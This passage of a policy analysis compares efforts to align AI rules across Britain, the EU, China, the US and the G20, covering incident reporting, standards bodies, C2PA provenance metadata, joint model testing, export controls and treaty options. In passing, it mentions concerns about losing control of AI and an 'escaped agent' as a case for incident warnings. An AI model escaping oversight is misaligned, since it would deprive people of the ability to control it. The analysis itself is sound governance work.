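- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
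- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

In the exchange transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham suggested that the independent experts could work inside the AI companies. He also quoted a letter from AISI, which believed, with high uncertainty, that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". AISI was especially concerned that companies are using AI to build their next models. Burnham told the MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The increase may partly reflect better detection or more willingness to report, but it explains some of the urgency.

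AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026, when Britain prepares to take over the presidency. The government then wants G20 members to agree the Manchester Compact at their November 2027 summit, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Burnham accepted that governments might need to introduce some safeguards before then.

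The guardrails are aims, so governments could agree to them without changing any rules. "Report incidents quickly" could mean the EU code's two-day deadline for serious disruptions of critical infrastructure, or whatever a company considers quick. "Independent experts" could mean testers with full access to a model, or consultants whom the developer chooses and pays. AISI's proposed standards could settle these details.

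Britain would also have to change more than the EU, whose law and code already cover incident reports and outside evaluation. Britain is asking the G20 to support some safeguards that are not yet in British law.

### What G20 ministers had already agreed

Less than three months before Burnham presented his guardrails, G20 ministers met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, with the US as host. Stan reports that the US urged the other members not to create new bodies to govern AI. In their joint statement of 2 September, the ministers asked each government to write its own rules for emerging technologies and to "preserve national sovereignty" over them. They allowed for "engagement in international discussions" but did not commit to common rules.

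They also endorsed *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026). Under these principles, governments should rely on existing rules for each sector where possible, write new ones only to fill gaps, and consider what people lose when adoption is delayed. This is close to Britain's approach since 2023, but harder to reconcile with a general law like the EU's AI Act. The EU could still agree because the principles are flexible and respect each member's legal framework.

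Burnham's guardrails and the ministers' statement overlap mainly in their optimism.

| Burnham's guardrail | Closest part of the G20 ministers' statement |
|---|---|
| Human control | "Secure and trustworthy" AI, with nothing on stopping a model |
| Openness and incident reports | No reporting duty for AI developers |
| Independent checks | AI could help countries compare safety and testing data, but no outside evaluators |
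| AI for good | Strong support for AI in health, education and other public services |
| Keeping AI from bad actors | Encourages access to secure and trustworthy models, with no specific limits |

The ministers hoped that AI tools could compare testing data from different countries and reduce duplicate tests. This could help interoperability, for example by showing a regulator that a foreign laboratory had already tested a product for the same fault. But for frontier models, the ministers did not specify which tests to run or which results would be too dangerous. They also affirmed that consumers would decide through free competition which models best meet their needs, although consumers cannot judge whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent.

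The U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026) quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, calling it "a historic moment of unity". But MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) reports that China accepted only part of a separate statement by finance ministers. At the innovation meeting in Chapel Hill, China's vice commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua, called for a global AI governance framework with broad support and for the UN to be the main channel for setting standards, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai. China's support for the innovation statement, a text about national sovereignty, is compatible with this call for global governance if China expects to have a say over any global rule before accepting it.

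Burnham's plan does not strictly contradict the statement either, because each country would still pass its own laws. His model is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on principles through the G20 and then implemented them at home. But the G20 also set up the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates standards and checks whether members follow them. The US doesn't want a body like that for AI. Without one, members could interpret the Manchester Compact as they liked, and nobody would be responsible for comparing the results.

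*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026), written for the think tank Chatham House, points out that Burnham would need both Washington and Beijing. The two agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). A smaller deal is also possible. The Greek news site enikos.gr, citing Politico, describes Burnham's plan as a "coalition of the willing". Such a coalition could agree on stricter terms, but people could still download a dangerous open model from a country outside it.

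### A first step or a substitute for law?

Supporters of summits can point to results achieved without binding law. Bletchley produced a shared scientific report and access for government testers, which had hardly existed before. Seoul set the expectation that large developers would publish safety frameworks, and the EU then asked for something similar in a code tied to legal duties. Officials who have agreed on what "loss of control" means can negotiate a rule about it more easily. Stan notes that national governments cite the G20's language when they act at home, even though the G20 cannot compel anyone.

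That last point also helps opponents of regulation. A government that wants to avoid a new AI law can now cite the Carolina Principles, just as one that wants more testing can cite Bletchley. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" because it gave too little attention to the speed and risks of AI progress. His company has an interest in how governments respond, but the Paris and New Delhi texts support his complaint.

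The stronger criticism, that summits let governments postpone laws, fits Britain better than the EU or China, which both introduced binding AI rules while attending summits. Business Quarter reports that Burnham told MPs common international principles should come before further national legislation. If Britain waits for the Manchester Compact, it won't start work on a frontier law until four years after Bletchley.

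His reasoning has some merit, since a British law written now might clash with whatever the G20 agrees. But that risk is small for some duties, such as a requirement to tell AISI about serious incidents. This would fit almost any final wording of the second guardrail, and Britain could show other governments how it works before asking them to adopt it.

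## Technical standards and market pressure

While ministers negotiate principles for the G20, engineers from many of the same countries are writing common technical rules for AI. Regulators can adopt those rules later, and companies may follow them anyway because making one product for worldwide sale is cheaper than making three. Neither route needs a treaty, but both are more likely to align technical specifications than to align how they are enforced.

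### Who writes international AI standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI, SC 42. According to ISO, the committee dates from 2017 and has an American chair and secretariat. Its members are national standards bodies, so the EU has no vote of its own. An early membership list from the committee includes China, the UK, France and Germany.

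A standard starts as a proposal that members vote on. Experts in a working group write drafts, members comment, and a full draft goes to another vote before publication. Following the standard is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires it. As of July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a fact sheet from Luxembourg, counted 44 published SC 42 standards and 48 in preparation.

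Members sometimes disagree about whether to start work on a standard. In October 2024 the committee resolved to hold a 12-week vote on a proposed standard for describing machine-learning models, with a Chinese expert as project editor. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) recorded objections from the UK and the US, and France was among seven countries that abstained. The resolution gives no reasons, so the objections may have had nothing to do with China. The committee went ahead despite them, whereas a G20 declaration needs every member's consent.

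### From an international text to a legal one

The European Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard covering particular legal duties. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, drafts it, and national members comment and vote. The Commission then checks the text against the law and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. According to the Commission, authorities must then presume that a company following the standard meets the matching legal requirements, unless they can show otherwise. The presumption applies equally to companies from outside the EU, including Chinese ones.

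According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, JTC 21 can adopt a text from ISO and IEC instead of writing its own, and SC 42 has had a group for working with JTC 21. The two committees developed a standard in parallel on logging, the automatic recording of what an AI system does. In its *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) expects this standard to support at least part of the AI Act's record-keeping duty if the Commission approves.

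The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage its AI, but the European Commission found that its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system the AI Act requires. CEN and CENELEC therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286. Their joint committee, JTC 21, had already declined to develop two other key standards with ISO and IEC, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024).

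China's standards administration can also adopt an international text, with or without changes. In 2024 it adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a recommended GB/T standard, which would become binding only if Chinese regulators made it a mandatory GB standard or required it in a regulation. A company can therefore use the same management system in China, the UK and the EU, but its ISO certificate won't give it the presumption of conformity under the EU's AI Act.

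### Why the EU's standards are late

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to develop the AI Act's standards by April 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that they missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2025, they set a new target of the end of 2026.

The newsletter adamleonsmith attributes the delays to the complexity of the standards, the standards bodies' limited resources, and JTC 21's need to find consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee. It adds that in some areas the Commission asked for standards where no established practice existed. Delays are common in European standardisation even where practice is established. For example, the revision of one cement standard has taken more than ten years.

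The public consultation on the draft of EN 18286 closed in January 2026 with 1,288 comments. The draft failed to win enough support, measured either by the number of national members or by their populations. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the standard's adoption to 12 July and its legal effect to 14 October. It was then the only harmonised standard for the AI Act. JTC 21 was still reorganising others, and between February and July it split a planned text on logging, transparency and human oversight into three.

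To save time, CEN and CENELEC gave six of the most delayed drafts to a small group of experts. They can also skip the final vote if the consultation goes well, in which case they hold comments from the consultation for the next version (CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025)). The wider committee still sees the drafts first, but a mistake that a company spots during the consultation may stay in the standard until the next version. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

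The missing standards were one reason the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They did not delay the rules on labelling or frontier safety, because the Commission uses codes of practice for both. By October 2026 it had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. A signatory to the 2025 Code can use it to show compliance, but according to the European Parliament's briefing, only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity.

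The main SC 42 standards on Portail Qualité's list cover subjects such as data quality, robustness and human oversight, and none is a test for hacking or bioweapons skills. One draft standard, on what data an AI incident report should contain, could still be useful for frontier safety. If the AI Office, the CAC and AISI all accepted the same form, a company would have to describe an incident only once, even though the deadlines and duties differed.

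### How C2PA's signed metadata works

The most important standard for labelling comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Suppose someone photographs a dry high street and then uses AI to add floodwater. If the camera and the editing software both support C2PA, each adds its own step to the history stored with the file.

1. The camera records that it created the picture. It also calculates a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and signs the record with a secret key.
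2. The editing software records that it opened and edited the picture, and notes that it used AI for the edit. It calculates a new hash and signs a new record, which keeps the camera's record as part of the history.
3. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature against a certificate from an authority it trusts.

If anyone changes the picture without adding a record, the hashes no longer match. Dublin Core (2026), a body that maintains metadata vocabularies, calls this hash the "hard binding" between the record and the content. C2PA explains that the AI notice belongs to a single step, so one file can show a human-made original followed by an AI-assisted edit. That would help with partly altered photographs, which commercial detectors handle badly.

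A valid signature shows who signed the record and that the file has not changed since, but not that the signer told the truth. A picture without a record is not necessarily genuine.

### C2PA at ISO and the ITU

ISO members have considered C2PA's specification as a draft standard, ISO/DIS 22144. It is on a fast track, so a positive vote leads directly to publication. *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information*, a response from ASIS&T, an association of information scientists, records a "no" vote. The reviewers thought the technical details were fine but objected to the draft's citations of outdated versions of other standards.

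ISO's approval would make C2PA easier for governments to adopt. Chinese officials, for example, may find it easier to cite a standard from ISO, to which China belongs, than a specification from an industry coalition with many American members. But a published standard can quickly fall behind the technology. The coalition released version 2.3 of its specification in February 2026 (C2PA, 2026). A related standard for trust in media, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — JPEG Trust* (2025), was due for revision about a year after publication.

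The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, works with ISO, IEC and industry groups on the authenticity of AI-generated media. In July 2025 they published a survey of existing standards and a paper for policymakers. China, the UK and every EU country belong to the ITU, so it is a natural place to discuss how different formats could work together. Neither paper requires anyone to use a particular format.

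### Can software translate the Chinese record?

One file can probably hold both a C2PA record and China's AIGC record, but a company might prefer software that converts one into the other. A comparison of the two formats suggests that most of the Chinese fields could be converted, with some loss.

| Chinese field | Possible place in C2PA | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Label: AI-generated | AI notice on the step that created the file | Little |
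| Label: possibly or suspected AI-generated | Extra statement added by the converter | C2PA's AI notice records what a tool did, not what a platform suspects |
| ContentProducer | Statement naming the provider | The Chinese record need not prove the name |
| ProduceID | Identifier in the record | Little |
| ContentPropagator and PropagateID | New record from the platform | The platform would have to sign it |
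| Reserved codes | Extra statement | They are optional and may be empty |

The main problem is trust, because a converter can sign a statement that it found an AIGC record naming ByteDance but cannot sign on ByteDance's behalf. If someone forged the Chinese record, the conversion would attach a valid signature to a false claim. A careful converter would therefore have to make clear that it was only passing on information.

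Converting in the other direction is easier because the Chinese format requires less information. The software could set the label to 1 and copy the provider's name and the item's number, but the detailed edit history would shrink to a single entry. Chinese platforms would also need to accept a record written by a converter rather than the original provider. Shared software could make the formats interoperable, but it would be up to regulators to decide whether a converted record satisfies the law.

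### Testing the same model together

For frontier models, governments have made more progress on shared testing than on formal standards. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot that was the first joint exercise of the international network of AI safety institutes. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, sticking to a given text, and performance in several languages, but not on dangerous abilities.

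A later exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while the UK led those on cybersecurity. The European Commission also took part. The institutes mainly wanted to compare testing methods, and they found that choices such as the number of attempts could affect the results. They also found problems in the agents' step-by-step records that a pass-or-fail result would have hidden.

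The number of attempts testers allow can change whether a model crosses a risk threshold. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of breaking into a practice network each time it tries. It will succeed at least once about 89% of the time if British testers allow ten independent attempts, but only 20% of the time if EU testers allow one. With the same 50% threshold, the two governments could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Joint exercises can expose such differences before anyone writes the threshold into a rule.

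China has no part in this work. Its nearest equivalent to the institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025, is not in the network. The planned channel between Beijing and Washington is for incidents and does not include Britain or the EU. Chinese testers can still learn from methods published elsewhere, which may make testing more alike, but this does not give British or European officials a way to repeat a Chinese test and check the result.

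### Do EU labelling rules spread through the market?

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules can spread without a treaty. If a company cannot afford to leave the EU market and cannot cheaply make a separate European version of its product, it will follow the EU's rule everywhere. Other governments may later copy the rule, partly because their own companies already comply with it.

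Market pressure is unlikely to make AI labels converge, because separate versions cost companies little. A company can turn a mark on or off according to the customer's location. ByteDance already varies its visible watermarks by location, and a company could limit an EU mark to Europe just as easily.

Some companies have worldwide policies. Google's and Meta's measures predate the EU's marking code, and ocpl describes the commitments of OpenAI, Google and other American companies to C2PA as voluntary. TikTok, already a C2PA member, joined the group's steering committee in July 2026, days before the EU's labelling duties began. The timing makes EU influence on TikTok plausible but doesn't prove it.

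EU law may matter more in keeping such policies in place. A company that has built a marking system for its European customers saves little by switching it off elsewhere, and doing so might annoy regulators or customers. A fair test would be to generate the same pictures from accounts in Paris, London and São Paulo before and after the EU's marking duty took full effect on 2 December 2026. If marks appeared in all three cities at the same time, the Brussels effect would be a good explanation.

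Visible labels are less likely to spread because the EU makes deployers responsible for them. A Greek news site that labels a deepfake for its readers has no influence over what a Brazilian site does with the same image generator. An advertiser running one campaign across several countries might use the EU icon everywhere to save trouble, but many deployers work in only one country.

### Do EU frontier safety rules spread?

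Frontier models fit Bradford's theory better. A company trains an expensive model once and sells it in many countries, so it cannot easily give Europeans a separate, safer set of weights. It also has no reason to repeat a bioweapons test for each market. Security is even harder to vary by market, because a thief who steals the model from a server in California has stolen the European version too. If the EU's rules lead a company to test its model or guard its servers better, people in Britain and China benefit as well.

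Legal duties to report risks to officials do not spread in this way. The company sends its model report to the AI Office but need not send a copy to AISI or the CAC. A European test may make a British hospital safer even if nobody in the British government sees the results.

The EU's influence on company safety policies is also hard to judge. The first of these policies and the Seoul commitments came before the 2025 Code, and other developers may have influenced DeepSeek's later policy as much as the EU did. Access to European customers is one of several possible reasons for companies to adopt such policies.

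Companies can avoid applying an EU rule worldwide by releasing a model later in Europe, or not at all. The Centre for the Governance of AI's figures on delayed and missing releases suggest that some companies do this, though not necessarily because of safety rules. Open weights create another way around the rules, because a developer could stay out of the European market while Europeans used copies of its model made elsewhere.

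Market pressure can also weaken regulation. If other governments share the British business secretary's fear of losing access to models, rules could converge towards those of the least demanding large market. The EU can resist this pressure more easily than Britain because its market is larger.

China's market is also large, but its rules have less influence on American frontier developers because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China.

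### Will the UK align its AI rules with the EU's?

The British government plans to move closer to some EU rules by choice. *The King's Speech 2026* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced a European Partnership Bill to "strengthen ties with the European Union", and Jones lists EU alignment among the subjects on the government's digital policy agenda. The speech presents the bill as a way to improve trade and does not mention AI. In May 2025, the UK and the EU agreed to negotiate closer alignment, mainly on food and farm products and carbon trading. The government has not announced a plan to adopt the AI Act's labelling or frontier safety duties.

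British experts are helping to write the standards that support the EU's AI Act. The British standards body, BSI, stayed in the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC after Brexit. Its *New Work Item Proposal* invited comments on a European guide to the Act's standards. JTC 21, the CEN and CENELEC committee on AI, scheduled its five-day meeting on the disputed draft of EN 18286 in London.

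Members of CEN and CENELEC normally have to publish European standards as national ones, so EN 18286 should also become a British Standard. A British company could then use the same quality management system at home and in the EU. British law would not require this, and the standard does not cover labels or the testing of frontier models.

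## How far political differences stand in the way

Governments want AI labels for different purposes, but their engineers can still agree on how to write a metadata record. Governments need political agreement to set common safety limits or issue warnings that a rival will believe. That agreement is hard to reach because they doubt each other's safety claims, the two countries with the most capable developers are rivals, and most governments would rather write their own rules.

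### Protecting viewers or tracing speakers

Under Article 1, China's Labelling Measures are meant to promote the healthy development of AI, protect the lawful rights of people and organisations, and safeguard the public interest. The EU requires marks mostly to prevent deception. These aims overlap most in cases of fraud, such as a fake recording of a company boss recommending a bogus investment. They overlap less in politics, because "public interest" is broad enough to justify silencing critics as well as stopping fraud.

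Sheehan and Singer rank political control first among China's motives. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* gives a more balanced view, attributing China's control of its information environment to both "political repression and genuine social ills". If either is right, European officials who helped build a common labelling system might also be helping Chinese police find people who make political jokes.

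China's rules do make such a search easier. Under the deep synthesis provisions, a service must verify users' real identity, for example by phone number or identity card, before letting them publish. If someone in Chengdu uses an AI app to make a clip of a local official asleep in a meeting and posts it under a nickname, the metadata can still lead an investigator to the provider, which may well have a log linking the clip to a phone number.

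The AI Act does not require people to prove their identity before publishing a clip. The EU's labelling code makes logging optional, and the signature in the metadata normally identifies a software company. European police can demand account details from a company, but a judge can refuse or overturn the demand, and mocking an official is rarely a crime.

The threat to anonymity therefore comes mostly from the identity checks, logs and speech laws that accompany the mark. A European platform could read China's AIGC record without adopting any of them, but European governments would have good reason to refuse any sharing of the logs or of a database of who generated what.

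Rules on satire are harder to reconcile. The EU applies a lighter disclosure rule to satire because Recital 134 of the AI Act protects freedom of expression and the arts. China has no equivalent, and even a correctly labelled joke about an official can break its other content rules. Neither system exempts political speech as such. A campaign consultant in the EU must label a deepfake of an opponent, but the AI Act usually requires nothing more.

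Some Chinese experts still want to cooperate on labels. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University lists deepfake detection and content provenance among the subjects on which China and the US could exchange methods, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Differences in what labels are for are a serious obstacle to harmonising the duties around them, but only a minor obstacle to agreeing on a mark that both sides' software can read.

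### What outsiders can check

Frontier safety rules depend much more on trust than labelling rules do. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire argues that China is very unlikely to accept real limits on its AI, that nobody could verify an agreement, and that Beijing would probably break it. McGuire led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under President Biden. He notes that China has long refused substantive arms control, and that its military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages.

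China also has doubts. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* mentions an article in Chinese state media that accused the US of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Cai says China would not accept being "folded passively" into reviews that the US alone had designed.

McGuire is too sweeping about verification, since some claims are easy to check from another country.

| Claim | What an outsider can check alone | What takes cooperation |
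|---|---|---|
| A file carries a mark | Metadata in a public format | Hidden watermarks, unless the detector is public |
| An open-weight model lacks a dangerous ability | Download the model and test it without safeguards | Whether the developer has kept a stronger version |
| A closed model's safeguards work | Send prompts through the public service | Tests with the safeguards off |
| An unreleased model is below a risk threshold | Almost nothing | The model itself, with its training and test records |
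| A developer has reported every serious incident | Cases with an outside victim who speaks up | Internal logs and interviews with staff |

A Chinese model can be easier for outsiders to test than an American one. Britain's AISI can test Moonshot's Kimi K3 without asking Moonshot or Beijing because the model's weights are open, but it needs Anthropic's consent to test a Claude model before release. But outside testing of open weights happens too late to prevent their release, and failing to find a dangerous ability does not prove that the model lacks it.

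The main difficulty is verifying promises about unreleased models. If China promised not to train a model above some level of hacking ability, foreign governments could find its large data centres on satellite images and estimate their electricity use, but they could not tell whether the chips inside were being used to train such a model or to recommend videos.

A foreign government would have to rely on reports for anything it couldn't see itself, and reports are more believable when people can safely contradict them. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic gave evidence to British MPs about their safety concerns. A Chinese engineer who contradicted an official account would be taking a much greater risk. The Communist Party oversees the courts, and China's leaders reject judicial independence as a Western idea, so a judge would be unlikely to help the engineer if the authorities wanted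 to keep an incident secret.

Chinese courts do rule against technology companies. In a case that ChinaFile describes, a Hangzhou company offered a quality-control supervisor a lower-paid job because AI could do much of his work, and dismissed him when he refused. The court found the dismissal illegal and ordered compensation, but the state had no secret to protect in that dispute. A model AI law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would fine companies that retaliate against safety whistleblowers at least 12 months' wages, and would cover broader concerns than the EU's AI Act. But it is only a scholars' draft, and its penalties apply to employers rather than ministries.

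Independent courts let a company or an employee challenge the official version, but they don't remove secrecy. American companies guard their trade secrets, and the US government can classify what its own testers find.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The EU and the UK depend on American and Chinese models but have no part in the talks on AI between the US and China. The first talks, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. The US sent technical experts, while China sent a delegation led by diplomats, who objected to American export controls. Later that year, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

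Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the Trump administration as initially lukewarm about reviving the talks. The administration's attitude changed after Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model's hacking abilities made it too dangerous to release publicly, and four meetings followed.

| 2026 | Result | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
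| May, leaders in Beijing | Agreement to start a government dialogue on AI | Agenda and participants |
| September, trade talks in the US | First AI dialogue | No detailed results made public |
| September, leaders in Washington | Formal AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | Who answers the call, and what happens next |
| November, leaders in Shenzhen | Agreement that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | How either side would check |

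After the May meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists. Trump was less sure about guardrails, telling Fox News that they were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other".

The US and Chinese governments described the September agreement in almost the same words, according to the statements reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The obvious difference is that the White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither statement sets a threshold for reporting an incident. A week before the leaders met in Shenzhen, Bessent said he hoped to build the warning channel and exchange standards for testing models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds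 Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel. It is also unclear whether officials held the round of the dialogue due in November.

The Shenzhen agreement is more surprising. McGuire had predicted that the two countries would probably give up the military advantages of AI only in nuclear weapons. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". If that account is accurate, the two leaders have gone further than McGuire expected, at least in words. But "major" is vague enough that, while it would surely cover ordering an invasion, it might not cover a small drone choosing its own target.

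Beijing also had a practical reason to talk. Lizzi Lee writes in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that China was at first sceptical of Mythos, seeing it as American hype or a pretext for shutting out Chinese users, but that officials then began to worry that American companies would develop powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed. This fear can support a narrow agreement between countries that still don't trust each other.

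### Export controls on chips and models

The US restricts the advanced chips that China needs to train frontier models. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, is the best that Chinese companies can buy, and they need a licence. Few have ordered it. Chinese AI companies want the computing power, but Chinese authorities held up purchases because they feared becoming more dependent on American technology.

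Another American rule on advanced chips took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for these chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the latest chip curbs among the threats to détente between the US and China.

The US government has also restricted access to models. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to limit foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all public use in response. By mid-July the government had lifted the controls on Fable 5 but still reserved the stronger Mythos 5 for approved American users. Lawfare argues that the episode did lasting damage to trust abroad. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its own model as free of "the risk of export controls".

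China proposed similar controls on 16 October. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would control the use of restricted technology on servers abroad, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. A factory in Munich could keep sending questions to a Chinese model over the internet, but running the next version on its own servers might require a Chinese licence. Already public models would be exempt, and the commerce ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports.

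The ministry says China's proposed export controls are partly meant to stop the misuse of AI systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. The controls are also about competition with the US, although Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports the official position that they target no particular country.

Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft appeared. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to a state media account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Public consultation on the draft closed on 15 November.

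These controls could matter for safety even if Beijing wants them mainly for other reasons. A developer can't publish weights on the internet for Chinese users only, so an export licence for an unpublished model could in practice become a licence to publish it. China has no other rule that makes a release depend on a model's abilities. It is impossible to tell from the draft whether officials would use the licence to ask about bioweapons or only about technological secrets.

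McGuire wants the US to tighten its controls much further. He puts China eight months behind the US and estimates that closing the loopholes could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. He argues that China would then fear American AI enough to negotiate, and would keep its promises because it would expect the US to catch any cheating. Beijing's reaction to Mythos gives this theory some support, since talks resumed after an American company showed what it could do.

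But pressure also gives China more reason to build its own chips, and if it succeeds, the US loses its leverage. Bessent says Chinese companies are already doing this, though he thinks they are many years behind. Just Security argues that the American strategy of controlling "chokepoints" no longer suits a world in which China publishes strong open-weight models. Cai warns more generally that the harder each country seeks security through technological advantage, the less secure both may become. McGuire's approach also would not help in the next year or two, when the gap would still be growing and both countries would be releasing stronger models.

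The US could instead trade chips for Chinese safety promises, but it could not easily take the chips back if China broke those promises. This is one reason McGuire wants to keep export controls out of the safety talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first AI dialogue of 2026 nevertheless took place within the economic and trade consultations. That setting makes a trade more tempting and a purely technical conversation harder.

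Because of the rivalry, others can decide whether Britain and the EU get a model at all. Before June, even the EU's cyber security agency had to wait weeks for an invitation to use Mythos. European and British officials could adopt the same tests and risk thresholds and still have no model to test if Washington or Beijing stopped its export.

### Can the G20 repeat its success after 2008?

Burnham hopes the G20 can do for frontier AI what it did for banking after the financial crisis. Carsten Jung of the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, doubts that it can repeat that success.

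There are good reasons for doubt. In 2008, banks were failing in several countries at once, and each government could see its own economy shrinking. Many of the banks needed public money, so they could hardly refuse new rules. AI companies, by contrast, are growing fast, and the US and Chinese governments both expect to gain from them. Trump told Fox News that the US was leading China "by a lot". If he believes that, he has less reason to accept limits on AI than leaders had to accept bank rules during the crisis.

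The events of 2026 are evidence that political differences need not prevent convergence, because the US and China both changed their positions without a catastrophe. The Trump administration initially had little interest in AI safety, but after Mythos it introduced voluntary government checks on new models before release. China first saw Mythos as possible hype, but later set up an incident channel with the US.

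So far, though, the US and China have moved towards talking to each other. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Jung's doubt looks justified for a full set of common rules like those for banks, but it is less convincing for a smaller agreement, such as one to warn other governments about an escaped agent.

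### The case for different rules

Trump objects to global rules partly on grounds of sovereignty, and other governments share this objection in milder forms. China prefers rules agreed by broad consensus at the UN, which would stop a few rich countries from writing them alone, but the US has not endorsed a central role for the UN. Britain and the EU each have their own established approach to defend.

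Some scholars think variety in rules is useful. Robert Keohane and David Victor argued in 2011 that, for climate change, a loose set of overlapping arrangements can adapt better than one comprehensive treaty. The same reasoning applies to AI, where a detailed global rule could be out of date before every country had ratified it. The ChinaFile contributor who wrote about China's two motives also thinks other governments can learn from Chinese regulation even if their goals differ, because it may reveal "which levers work and which don't".

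The case for letting governments try different rules is strong on labelling. China makes platforms look for AI-generated content and the EU does not, so Britain's labelling taskforce can study both approaches before making recommendations. If one fails, the damage is mostly confined to the jurisdiction that chose it. But governments can only learn from each other's experiments if someone measures the results, and China's campaign totals don't measure them.

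The argument for letting countries set different rules and learn from the results is much weaker for dangerous models with open weights. If one country allowed such a release, others would learn something, but they would also share the harm. A common minimum standard makes more sense here than for rules on satire or label size.

### Treaty, safety floor or technical exchange

Proposals for cooperation differ mainly in how much they ask rivals to promise.

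| | Binding treaty | Narrow safety floor | Technical exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| What governments would do | Accept common duties for developers | Agree on a few minimum safeguards | Share testing and safety methods |
| What could converge | Duties and enforcement | Duties on the worst risks | Technical specifications for tests |
| Checks needed | Extensive, including inside companies | Fewer, if the floor covers only visible acts | None |
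| Main weakness | Rivals would have to allow inspections | Secret models could escape it | Nobody has to act on what they learn |

The British parliamentary business committee wants an international convention on AI. It could fill gaps that national law cannot, because it could oblige every party to control its own developers. But it would also need inspectors with access to unreleased models, and American and Chinese companies are unlikely to welcome officials from each other's countries into their laboratories.

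A safety floor would cover only a few dangers and leave the rest to national law. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping US-China framework "unrealistic" and recommends cooperation in narrow areas where both countries face the same risk. She also warns that one side could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, which is a good reason for the floor to include incident warnings.

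Another ChinaFile contributor suggests that companies that make synthetic DNA screen their orders for parts of dangerous viruses. This safeguard would be unusually practical because it would work even if the customer got the instructions from an AI model that nobody had inspected. It would not prevent cyberattacks, which don't require a laboratory.

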